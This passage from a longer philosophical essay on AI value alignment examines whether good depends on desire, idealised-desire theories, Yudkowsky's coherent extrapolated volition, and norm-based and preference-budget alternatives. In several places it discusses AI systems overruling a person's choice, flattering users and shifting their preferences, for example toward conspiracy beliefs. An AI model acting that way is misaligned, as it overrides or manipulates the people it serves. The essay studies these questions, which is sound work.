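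The same question arises about human desires. Ana may want roses because she thinks they would make her garden better. If "better" only meant "closer to what Ana wants", she would want the roses because she thinks she wants them. It is hard to say both that she wants the roses because they are good and that they are good because she wants them.

If some things are good regardless of what Ana wants, and her desires respond to their goodness, then her desires are only evidence of what is good. A machine that aimed at the good would follow any better evidence it had. Suppose Ana has to choose between two medical treatments. She wants the better one 80 per cent of the time, the machine identifies it 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right in about 83 per cent of cases, so it would overrule her. Russell's first principle rules this out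 by making human preferences the objective itself.

If things are good because people desire them, an AI system has no grounds for overruling people who know the relevant facts. But then nothing outside their desires can correct those desires. If years of hardship have taught someone to want very little, then only that little is good for them.

People may answer this question differently depending on what is desired. Most would agree that a flavour of ice cream is good for Ana because she likes it, but deny that a stranger's pain would become good if she wanted it.

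### From "desired" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill tried to argue from desire to value in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible or a sound audible is that people see or hear it. Similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so Mill concluded that happiness is desirable.

G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a visible thing is one that people can see, but a desirable thing is one that people ought to desire. If a sailor sees a ship, that proves that people can see it, but if he desires revenge, that proves only that people can desire it, not that they ought to.

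Mill's defenders point out that he was offering desire as evidence of what is good, not defining "desirable". This clears him of confusing two senses of the word, but anyone who treats desire as evidence of value needs some reason to think it is reliable.

Henry Sidgwick suggested another meaning of "desirable", which is what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like (quoted in Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. With a perfect forecast, she would no longer want the marriage. Her present desire is therefore mistaken, but the standard for judging it is still one of her own desires, the one she would have if she knew more.

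### What people would want in ideal conditions

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) debated a general form of this idea in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. A dispositional theory explains a property by how something would respond in certain conditions, as one might explain "fragile" by what happens when a glass falls. According to Lewis, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He adds that anyone who accepts this must say what valuing is, which things are of the right kind, who "we" are, and which conditions are ideal.

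The theory could explain how a judgement about value can be both a belief and a motive. As Smith observes in his part of the symposium, people argue about right and wrong as if one side must be mistaken, which suggests they are stating beliefs. They also expect someone who judges an act to be right to have some desire to do it, although beliefs and desires are different states. If the judgement is a belief about what one would want in suitable conditions, its connection with desire is easier to understand.

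Smith also explains why actual desires seem too weak a basis for morality. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that the people who defended Leningrad in the Second World War didn't need reason to require them to love their city. Smith agrees, because they loved it from having grown up there, and it would be absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. But people who fight for justice think that justice merits their devotion, and they do disapprove of someone who cares nothing for it. Smith infers that they think their reasons should convince any rational creature. This is good evidence of how people think about morality but, as Smith acknowledges, it doesn't show that any such reasons exist.

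An old objection to theories of this kind is that they are circular:

1. The theory has to say which conditions are ideal.
2. If the ideal conditions are whichever ones make people desire what is good, the theory is empty.
3. If the theorist describes the conditions without using words for value, people in those conditions may have bad desires.

The theory therefore either assumes what is good or fails to correct people's desires.

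The first premise is hard to deny, since hypnosis and blows to the head change desires too. The second describes a vicious circle, like a definition of the factorial without a base case. If roses are good, the ideal conditions are those that make people want roses, and the same is true of nettles, so the theory doesn't rule out any view of what is good. A theorist may still use some evaluative terms, such as "reasoning well", if she can explain them without mentioning what is worth wanting.

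The third premise is plausible because more knowledge doesn't necessarily make people kinder. A well-informed sadist knows exactly how much his victim suffers and enjoys that suffering. Someone who thinks all value comes from desire could reply that calling the sadist's desire "bad" assumes a standard she rejects. But her theory still has a problem if one person's desires would differ under two sets of conditions that are equally plausible as ideal.

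### One person and two sets of conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. Suppose Ana, who gives a good deal of money to strangers, learns that it would do the same to her. She could be idealised in two ways:

| | Ana knows all the facts, including what the novel does to readers | Ana knows all the facts and has read the novel |
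|---|---|---|
| What she wants to do with her money | Give it to strangers | Spend it on herself |
| What she thinks of the other Ana | The novel has corrupted her | She has missed something important |

If Ana should pursue whatever she would want in ideal conditions, then what she should pursue depends on which column describes those conditions. A value-first theorist could say that the ideal Ana is the one who sees that strangers matter, but on a desire-first theory there is no such fact for her to see.

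One test of whether the novel changed Ana by illegitimate means is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. If so, its success had nothing to do with what it persuaded her of. As Carlsmith notes, that test would also count against love of one's home town, because someone who grew up elsewhere would have loved a different town. The test also might not rule out the novel, since a book can change people because of what it says.

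Ana can't settle the matter by asking her ideal self, since each possible ideal self approves of the conditions that produced it. Carlsmith concludes that such approval is too easy to get. Someone who brainwashed Ana into wanting only paper clips could probably also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

### A reason for improving desires

David Enoch raises a different objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). As Sobel explains, Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised desires would always give the right answers, so he doesn't rely on the third premise. He argues that a desire theorist would still have no good reason to use idealised desires instead of actual ones.

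Enoch compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working battery makes the watch more accurate. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, changing the battery would accomplish nothing. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's desires if they track an independent truth about value. If her desires determine what is good, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to track more accurately. Enoch adds that giving the right answers isn't enough to justify a theory, since philosophers could in principle construct many theories that do.

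Sobel replies that the improved desires are more accurate about the thing desired. To find out which ice cream Ana likes best, a careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, vary their order, and make sure that toothpaste hadn't spoiled the first one. He does this so that she responds to what the ice cream really tastes like, and he needs no view about which flavour she ought to prefer. In Sobel's view, a desire based on false beliefs is in a sense not a desire for the thing as it is. For example, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination.

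This is a good answer to Enoch's challenge, because it gives a reason for correcting desires that doesn't assume which ones are worth having. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information in order to get the answers they wanted, since nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want. But there are limits to what his answer can do:

- Accurate information corrects the bride's desire but not the sadist's, so the third premise still stands for anyone who thinks that cruelty is bad whoever wants it.
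- It doesn't say whether Ana should read the novel. Both versions of her may have an equally accurate picture of what strangers need and of what money can buy.
- A perfect forecast may be impossible. Sobel himself had argued that nobody can compare all her possible first kisses from experience, because after the first few she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone.

Sobel also considers the suggestion that the ice cream tester only helps Ana find the means to what she wanted all along, a flavour she will enjoy. On that view, her basic desires never need correcting. He notes that Enoch wouldn't accept this either, because it still gives some of a person's actual desires priority over others, and Enoch would ask for a reason for that too. The title of Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, makes clear that Sobel had not persuaded him.

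### Choosing the ideal conditions

Carlsmith himself criticizes the assumption behind the first premise, that some set of conditions has the authority to settle what a person should value. He considers three ways of choosing the conditions and finds fault with all of them.

A theorist might choose the conditions under which a person's desires determine what is good without consulting that person's attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but a being who had it would be very unlike a human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light that compute something no human could understand, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. If the being's values are by definition the ones Carlsmith should have, the being is right. But Carlsmith can't tell whether it has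 discovered something precious or become an alien. Requiring full information also leaves open how to settle conflicts between the things a person wants for their own sake.

The theorist might instead use the conditions for reflection that the person herself favours now. This stays close to her, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want. It also treats her present view of reflection as infallible, though if her favourite method implied that she should give up something she loved, she might reasonably conclude that the method was at fault.

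The remaining option is to use the conditions she would favour if she were idealised. This either raises the question of how to idealise her for that purpose, and so on without end, or leads to the easy self-approval of the two Anas. Adding checks doesn't help much. Suppose the right answer is whatever ten copies of a person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers.

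He concludes that people can learn from what they would want in other conditions, but must decide for themselves how much authority to give those desires. This avoids the circularity by dropping the claim that ideal conditions define what is good. On this view, a person who decides not to read the novel is partly choosing who to be. It is harder to see how a machine could follow this advice on her behalf, because it can show her what each choice would lead to, but if it chooses for her, it is deciding who she will be.

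### Idealised desire as an AI's goal

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a very powerful AI a goal of this kind. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and "extrapolating" for working this out. The AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity and act on the result.

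Yudkowsky summarises our coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI must therefore not imagine each person deciding alone. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and leave the future open where it can't predict what they would decide. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish shared by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one shared by 60 per cent.

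The clause about the people we wish we were is the main reason immoral desires don't count as part of a person's volition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but the AI can see that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

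This result depends on what Fred hopes for. By the same clause, a man who admired ruthlessness and was ashamed of his occasional pity would become more ruthless. Yudkowsky can appeal to other people's wishes to stop him, since the AI combines everyone's volition. He also replies more generally to those who fear that people are simply bad. Anyone who recoils from an imagined future is using a standard that exists in a human mind, and the extrapolation draws on the part of her that recoils. This is a good reply if the standard survives the extrapolation, but a weaker one if the people who have thought longest turn out to have lost it, like the readers of the novel.

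Yudkowsky intends the proposal to work whichever way one answers Socrates' question. If some moral argument would convince any human who listened with an open mind, people's extrapolated selves would accept it, and the AI would act on it. If there is no such argument, the AI would still act on people's wishes. But the proposal covers only truths about value that humans could come to recognise. The AI would not look for any others unless people wished it to.

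### Interpreted as we wish that interpreted

Yudkowsky's definition also includes people's wishes about the extrapolation itself. The AI should extrapolate people's volition as they wish, so it checks whether a person wants a particular desire to count before it works out what their extrapolated self would choose. The result should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", by which Yudkowsky means that the procedure can rewrite or even replace itself. If people decided that they would rather not have their volition extrapolated at all, the AI would become something else or shut down.

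The clause, read as a definition, seems to create an endless regress, because the AI must also interpret people's wish about how it should interpret their wishes. Yudkowsky avoids this by having the programmers supply a first procedure, which must be well defined before anyone runs it. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The AI uses this procedure to find out which procedure people would prefer, switches to that one, and repeats.

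Whether the process settles down depends on how people's answers vary with the procedure. Let w be the weight that a procedure gives to people's considered wishes over their immediate ones, from 0 to 1, and let F(w) be the weight they would choose after a procedure with weight w had extrapolated them. The AI is looking for a fixed point, a weight for which

F(w) = w

Suppose F(w) = 0.3 + 0.5w. Programmers who start with w = 0 get 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525, while those who start with w = 1 get 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.65. Both sequences approach 0.6. The circularity is harmless here because people's views have some content that doesn't depend on the procedure, just as Ana's did when she deferred to the machine only partly.

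But F could take other forms. If people always endorsed whichever procedure had extrapolated them, F(w) would equal w for every weight. Every starting point would be a fixed point, and the clause would leave the programmers' choice unchanged. If each procedure made people want the opposite, so that F(w) = 1 − w, a starting weight of 0.3 would lead to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever. If people chose 0 after any weight below one half and 1 after any weight above it, the programmers' first guess would determine which of two very different futures followed.

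Yudkowsky acknowledges that different initial procedures may lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion. He says he could accept this as long as people ended up with "a Nice Place to Live". This is sensible, but it judges the results by a standard he already has. He also admits that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers' choices may have enormous effects.

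The proposal is also causally circular. The AI is supposed to predict whether today's choices threaten things that people will later value, but its own actions will help determine what they value. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still trying to find an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite recursion. The AI could instead predict what people would have come to value if nobody had switched it on. That breaks the causal circle but doesn't determine which of two fixed points to choose.

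### Doing what someone would have wanted

An instruction to do what someone would have wanted can be ordinary. Suppose Ana goes away and leaves her house-sitter a note: "If anything comes up, do what I would have wanted." When a pipe bursts, he calls a plumber. He needs no theory of ideal conditions, because Ana already wants dry floors and would only have to learn about the pipe to want a plumber. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, which the person would readily agree with if someone explained it to her. The wishes produced by a long-distance extrapolation would be incomprehensible to her.

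Critics of longer extrapolations object that small accidents, such as a person's mood or the order in which she hears the arguments, may lead her to different conclusions. Defenders reply that if several answers are acceptable, it doesn't follow that every answer is. A house-sitter who can't tell whether Ana would prefer tulips or daffodils still knows that she wouldn't want her house set on fire. Carlsmith similarly concedes that, although his possible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal, few of them are likely to want to eat as many bricks as possible.

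Another defence is to stop the extrapolation early. If Ana thought for ten times as long with twice the intelligence, her views might develop in a fairly consistent direction, even if they had no stable limit after a billion years. Yudkowsky builds in some similar caution by letting people's distant future selves veto an action more easily than demand one. If they placed a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

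Both defences make the goal safer but change its justification. A designer who stops after ten years of reflection, or accepts any of several results, can't claim that the result is right because people would ideally want it. She has to judge that it is good enough by people's current standards. This is less ambitious than defining the good, but it gives the circular definition a starting point, because people's present desires have content before the AI extrapolates anything.

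### What evolution may have done to human values

Even if everyone reached the same conclusions on reflection, they might all share a mistake. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) examines arguments that human values are unreliable because natural selection shaped them. In its example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

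Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on people's values on the grounds that natural selection shaped those values but doesn't track truths about value, since creatures can leave more descendants without knowing what is really good. Some versions target particular values, such as egoism or the desire for retribution, and others target all moral values. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial.

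Appealing to idealised desire does little to answer the general version of the argument. Fred can learn which box holds the diamond by looking inside, but if evolution gave him mistaken values, he will use those same values to decide which moral arguments are convincing and what sort of person to become. Dale and Saad point out that telling the AI to follow the true moral theory doesn't avoid the problem either, because the judgement that it should is one of the value judgements the argument calls into question.

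How serious this is depends on the answer to Socrates' question. If value is independent of desire, evolution may have led people away from it, and extrapolating their desires may take them further away. But if value comes from desire, there was no independent value for evolution to lead them away from. The philosopher Sharon Street uses a debunking argument to support a view of this second kind, on which moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare the case with etiquette. Nobody worries that history has given people false beliefs about which fork to use, because different customs would have made different forks correct.

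On that view, a machine that extrapolates desires would still have to deal with debunking arguments, because people who knew more would know about evolution. Some might decide that their attachment to their own children over strangers' children was only an evolutionary device and try to get rid of it. Others might accept the same explanation and love their children as much as before. An extrapolation that included both groups would need a rule for deciding whether learning where a desire came from is a reason to give it up, and people may disagree about that too. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to such uncertainty, which roughly means giving rival moral views a share of influence without first settling which is correct. Somebody would still have to decide which views to include and how much influence each gets.

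## Desires that take shape together with their objects

A system can extrapolate or correct Ana's desires only if she has some. Often she has only the beginning of one. Suppose she hears a trio in a bar and tells her AI assistant that she would like to get into jazz. She can't name three jazz musicians, and most of the jazz she has heard bored her. Two years later she spends her evenings listening to Thelonious Monk, a pianist whose jagged playing she would once have switched off, and she says that this is what she wanted.

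Nobody has manipulated Ana, and the assistant did what she asked. But it is hard to say which desire it was serving on the first day. She had never heard of Monk, so she didn't want to hear him, and she might have come to love something else. This is the second form of the objection that desire and its object become aims together. If people often settle what they want by pursuing it, a system whose goal is to serve their desires will often start without a settled target, and its help will partly determine what that target becomes.

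The sandwich drone was protected because its customer already wanted her lunch in one place or the other. The assistant also lacks this protection. Suppose Ana has an 80 per cent chance of coming to love bebop, a fast and intricate style of jazz, if the assistant mostly plays her bebop, and a 20 per cent chance if it mostly plays her swing. The assistant can then rig what it learns by choosing the records, even if its only goal is to learn her taste.

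### Ends that people form along the way

The philosopher John Dewey held that people form their desires in this way from infancy. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used the term "ends-in-view" for the ideas of outcomes that guide people's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Dewey, a newborn cries from hunger without any idea of getting something by it. It acts on a desire only once it has noticed that crying brings milk and cries in order to be fed. Its parents' responses also shape what it later wants.

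Dewey thought that people keep revising their ends as they learn what pursuing them involves. He retold Charles Lamb's comic story in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that if an end had value regardless of the means, the villagers would not be foolish. But a villager with two fixed desires, a weak one for pork and a strong one for a house, would also stop burning houses. The story shows that people have to weigh their desires against each other, which an ordinary utility function can represent.

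The encyclopedia's comparison of a novice with a connoisseur is better evidence for Dewey's view. Both may like the same record, but the connoisseur knows which features of it she likes, and has heard enough to be confident that she won't later notice something that puts her off. On the first day, Ana couldn't have wanted the things she later listens for, such as the beats Monk leaves empty, because she couldn't hear them. In a passage from his Gifford Lectures reproduced by the Gifford Archives, Dewey criticised theories in which people's likings exist independently of thought, and thought only deals with them afterwards.

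However, Dewey used "desire" in an unusual sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he meant something closer to an intention or a plan that a person has adopted. Plans naturally take shape as people carry them out, but the desires behind them might still be complete from the start, so the objection needs a further argument.

Two later philosophers disputed Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. One was Aurel Kolnai, in his paper "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). People have many ends at once, so when they ask whether to take some means, they are also asking how much the ends it would help or harm matter to them. If Ana is thinking about giving up her choir for a jazz workshop on the same evening, she may have no settled view of how much singing matters to her until she has to decide.

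David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), considered people who start with a vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying job or an amusing evening. Their difficulty is working out what would count as one. They can't look for means until they have some answer, and if the means prove too hard to find, they may look for a different answer. Petersen's specificationism describes deliberation in this way. "Getting into jazz" could mean dancing to it, playing it, knowing its history or listening to it closely, and a record of Monk is a means to only some of these.

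Russell's test with two films does not settle what Ana wants. She would watch one film of her life with Monk and another of her life with swing, then say which she prefers. If she watches them with a beginner's ear, she will miss most of what makes the later evenings worth having. If the films train her to hear it, they will change her as the two years did, and her answer will reflect what she wants after that change.

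### Learning to care about something

Wiggins's deliberator fills in the details of something she already wants. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how people can rationally come to value something they don't yet value. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet. The student may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

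Her reason for listening isn't obvious. If she already loved music as she hopes to, she wouldn't need the class, and if she only wanted a good grade, she would do no more than the grade required. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully appreciate. The chocolate, or her admiration for the teacher, keeps her going until she has a better reason, and she knows that she doesn't yet understand well why music matters. Callard contrasts this with ambition. Someone who sets out to get rich usually already knows what she likes about money.

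Callard has to answer Hume's dilemma, since Ana's love of Monk seems either to follow from desires she already had or to be an arbitrary change. Callard answers it by giving priority to the later self. Ana's early efforts make sense because of the person she is trying to become, whose values she is trying to live up to.

This fits the way people talk about learning to love something, but a designer can't simply copy it. A system that took its standard from the later self would be following the final objective, which favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Callard's account could help distinguish the student from Bob. The student does the work herself and knows all along that she only half understands what she is aspiring to, whereas Bob was content with his views until the system changed them. A designer who relied on this difference would have to protect the person's own part in the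 change. A pill that made Ana love Monk overnight would give her the new desire without any aspiration, and if loving Monk were all she cared about, she might still want to take it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Learning to love an art form is a slow business, and people might still have finished desires about simpler things, such as money. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this by offering people bets. In "Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling" (1973), they reported an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where the players used their own money. One pair of bets was:

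| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 11 − 2 = 9 chips |
| Bet B | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips |

The players chose between the two bets and separately named the price at which they would sell each one. They chose A and B about equally often, but priced B higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen A, 87 per cent asked more for B. A player who wanted A more than B should not have valued B more highly, so at least one of her two answers did not reflect a ranking she already had.

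A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between options focus more on the chance of winning. Kanwal and Tran draw on this research to argue that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. They also review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant that asked Ana to choose between Monk and Duke Ellington in her first week might therefore create some of the preference it recorded.

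Dewey had suggested an explanation in the chapter "Educational Values" of *Democracy and Education* (1916), which is online at Owl Eyes. He imagines a man who enjoys talking to friends at one time and hearing a symphony at another. The question of which is worth more doesn't arise until he has to give up one for the other, and having to choose "establishes an order of preference".

The casino experiment gives only limited support to the claim that desires are unfinished. The two bets have the same average result, so the players had little reason to favour either, and the method of asking could easily change which one they favoured. Presumably they all arrived wanting to win chips rather than lose them, and that desire didn't depend on how the experimenters put the question. Their answers varied on how to weigh a better chance of winning against a bigger prize, and many of them had probably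 never needed a view about that.

### Desires that are settled in advance

Some desires are definite before anyone pursues them. A person with her hand on a hot stove wants the pain to stop, and anything that stops it without harming her further will satisfy her. Other desires may outweigh this one, as they do for a runner in the last miles of a marathon, but they don't change what would satisfy it. Many requests to an assistant, such as finding a train that arrives before nine, are just as definite, and the second objection fails for all desires of this kind.

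Even an unfinished desire rules out many results. If the assistant had taught Ana to bluff about jazz at parties, or had got her to love polka, it would have failed, and she could have told it so on the first day. Her case is therefore very different from complete deference to the machine. Her desire sets a range of acceptable results, and the objection applies only to the choice within that range.

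That choice can still matter a great deal. Suppose gentle background jazz falls within the range. Ana would enjoy it from the first week, rate it highly and perhaps never go any further, whereas Monk would bore her for months. An assistant that maximised her satisfaction over those two years might well choose the background music, and nothing she wanted on the first day would clearly count against that decision.

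Her later approval wouldn't show that the assistant had chosen correctly, either. If Ana would have tired of everything except Monk, whatever the assistant had played first, then it discovered a taste that was in some sense already hers. But if she would have come to love bebop, swing or bluegrass, depending on where it started, and would have said each time that this was what she had wanted, then her saying so is no evidence that she wanted it on the first day. Most real tastes probably lie between these cases, and nobody can rerun the two years to find out which one Ana's is closer to.

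### Norms for the system's role

If desires are often unfinished, designers could give a system a different target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are useful evidence of what people value but should not be the target. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first assesses her options under several concepts, such as beauty or health, then trades these assessments off where she can, and finally decides. Sometimes she can't make the trade-off. For example, she may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other and yet not find them equally good.

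Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss people who change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. An AI system could handle some changes of preference by estimating what a person would want if she were better informed. This doesn't work for a genuine change of values, because the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. Ana loves Monk, but her interest in jazz might have taken other directions with equally good information.

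They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values grow without manipulating or restricting them, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf. With Ana, it would behave roughly like a good music teacher, who plays her a variety of records and tells her what to listen for.

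Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that developers already train systems on norms, whatever they call the method. Raters who compare answers for a preference model usually have to judge which answer follows the instructions better or is more truthful. These are judgements of whether something is good of its kind. A rater who dislikes jazz can still tell which of two explanations of Monk's harmony is clearer. If this is right, the raters never reported their own desires, and training doesn't depend on whether those desires were fully formed.

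The claim is convincing for paid raters with written instructions, but less so for the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in its withdrawn update to ChatGPT, since users may click the button just because an answer pleased them. Even in the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied, people favoured answers that agreed with the user, which few would defend as a norm for assistants. Raters' choices seem to reflect their own tastes and mistakes as well as their judgement about the norm. An assistant trained perfectly on the norm would still have to work out what each user values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, but regard it as a separate task from learning how to help.

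### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran focus on the path that a person's preferences take. Besides the limits on inner conflict and later dissatisfaction, their Constructive Alignment framework limits how far a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline. Let Δ_t be the distance at step t between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The system must satisfy

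Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ for every t

where B is a budget for the total influence and δ is the most that her preferences may differ from the baseline at any one step. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should also keep her future options open.

The effect of the budget depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that Ana's taste is measured by the percentage of her listening time that she wants to give to jazz, and that B is 30 points:

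| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total distance from the assistant's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 15 | 30 | 40 | |
| Baseline: on her own | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 + 25 + 35 = 70 |
| Baseline: with a human teacher | 15 | 25 | 45 | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 |

The assistant far exceeds the budget if the designers compare it with leaving Ana alone, but stays well within it if they compare it with a human teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education, and they say the right comparison depends on the context. This flexibility is sensible, since nobody would want a teacher who left pupils as they were. But the designers then make most of the judgement about how much influence is acceptable when they choose the baseline, and the formula only applies that judgement.

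In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems, and the institutions that use them, work with "thick" models of value, which are structured records of what people care about. A preference ordering shows that Ana ranks Monk above background jazz, but not whether she does so because she enjoys the music, wants to impress a colleague or can't break a habit. Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who at first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion decided on reflection that they cared about the girl having the chance to consult trusted mentors with more life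 experience.

Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one of these values to another in a given situation. These judgements form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to find the values that people regard as wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

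This method suits unfinished desires better than a ranking does, because it allows people's answers to develop during the interview. That also makes it harder to show that they held the resulting values beforehand, and the interviewer is itself an AI system that might influence them. Kanwal and Tran complain that full-stack alignment describes the desired coherence but not how to train a system to produce it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

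### Who approves the norms

Somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, which baseline is fair and which changes make a person wiser. If people's approval settles these questions, the alternatives also seem to depend on human desire. Kanwal and Tran concede that their framework doesn't determine what a system should do without further commitments about which changes count as improvements. The moral graph consists of people's judgements, and its 89 per cent figure measures approval. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to follow norms that the people affected negotiate or would agree to. Appealing to what people would agree to raises the same question about ideal conditions as appealing to idealised desire. Actual negotiators may also have unfinished desires, since few people know what they want from an AI music teacher before they have had one.

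One way to stop this regress is to appeal to what people want to want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants this craving not to move him to act. The latter is a second-order desire, because it is about another of his desires. Frankfurt thinks it shows that the addict sides against the craving. If second-order desires have this authority, a system could use them to determine which norms and changes are acceptable.

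Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't explain why it should prevail. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too. Frankfurt had already argued that the series can end without being arbitrary. In his view, when someone identifies decisively with a desire, no question remains for him about whether he wants to want it, and desires of higher orders add nothing.

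This accurately describes how people stop asking, but a system can make a person stop asking. Zinke's example of first changing someone's higher-order wishes shows how. Edelman and colleagues make a related criticism of theories that use preferences about preferences to correct ordinary ones. They argue that such theories need outside standards to determine which preferences count, because a preference ordering alone doesn't contain them.

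Second-order desires also don't give the assistant a complete target. Ana's wish to get into jazz is largely a second-order desire, since she wants to enjoy something that bores her. It can guide how the assistant helps her, because she may welcome lessons and refuse a pill. But it is as vague as the taste it refers to, and doesn't determine whether she should end up liking Monk or swing.

The best answer open to critics of preference-based alignment is that their proposals treat human desire as the source of a rule, not as a quantity for the system to increase. Drivers' approval may be what gives a speed limit its authority, but nobody builds a car to maximise that approval. A car built to stay within the limit does so even if its owner is in a hurry, and changing her mind about the law wouldn't improve its performance. Likewise, a system that follows a norm people have adopted doesn't score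 higher when they approve of the norm more. People also don't need a perfect first rule, because they can start with the norms they already have for teachers and assistants and revise them when they cause trouble.

This removes the incentive to influence people but not the influence itself. The people who revise the norms will talk to assistants every day, and an assistant may shift their views about good assistance without aiming to. So the critics need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission, or if it makes sense of a conflict between two older values. For example, respect for a listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

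Ana can pass the first test. She can point to a phrase where the bass player answers Monk, which she used to miss, and anyone can check that it is on the recording. Bob will also say that he now notices things he used to miss, but the conspiracy he describes isn't there. The test depends on a fact about the world, not on how pleased each is with the change. It is less useful when a change doesn't depend on facts that others can check. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question.

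The test doesn't show that Ana should have spent two years on Monk instead of bluegrass, which also has plenty that a beginner misses. Her desire on the first day didn't settle this, and no norm for music teachers is likely to. The assistant can't avoid influencing her somewhat, because it has to play her something first. But it can play her both, tell her the choice is open, and let her decide which to continue with.
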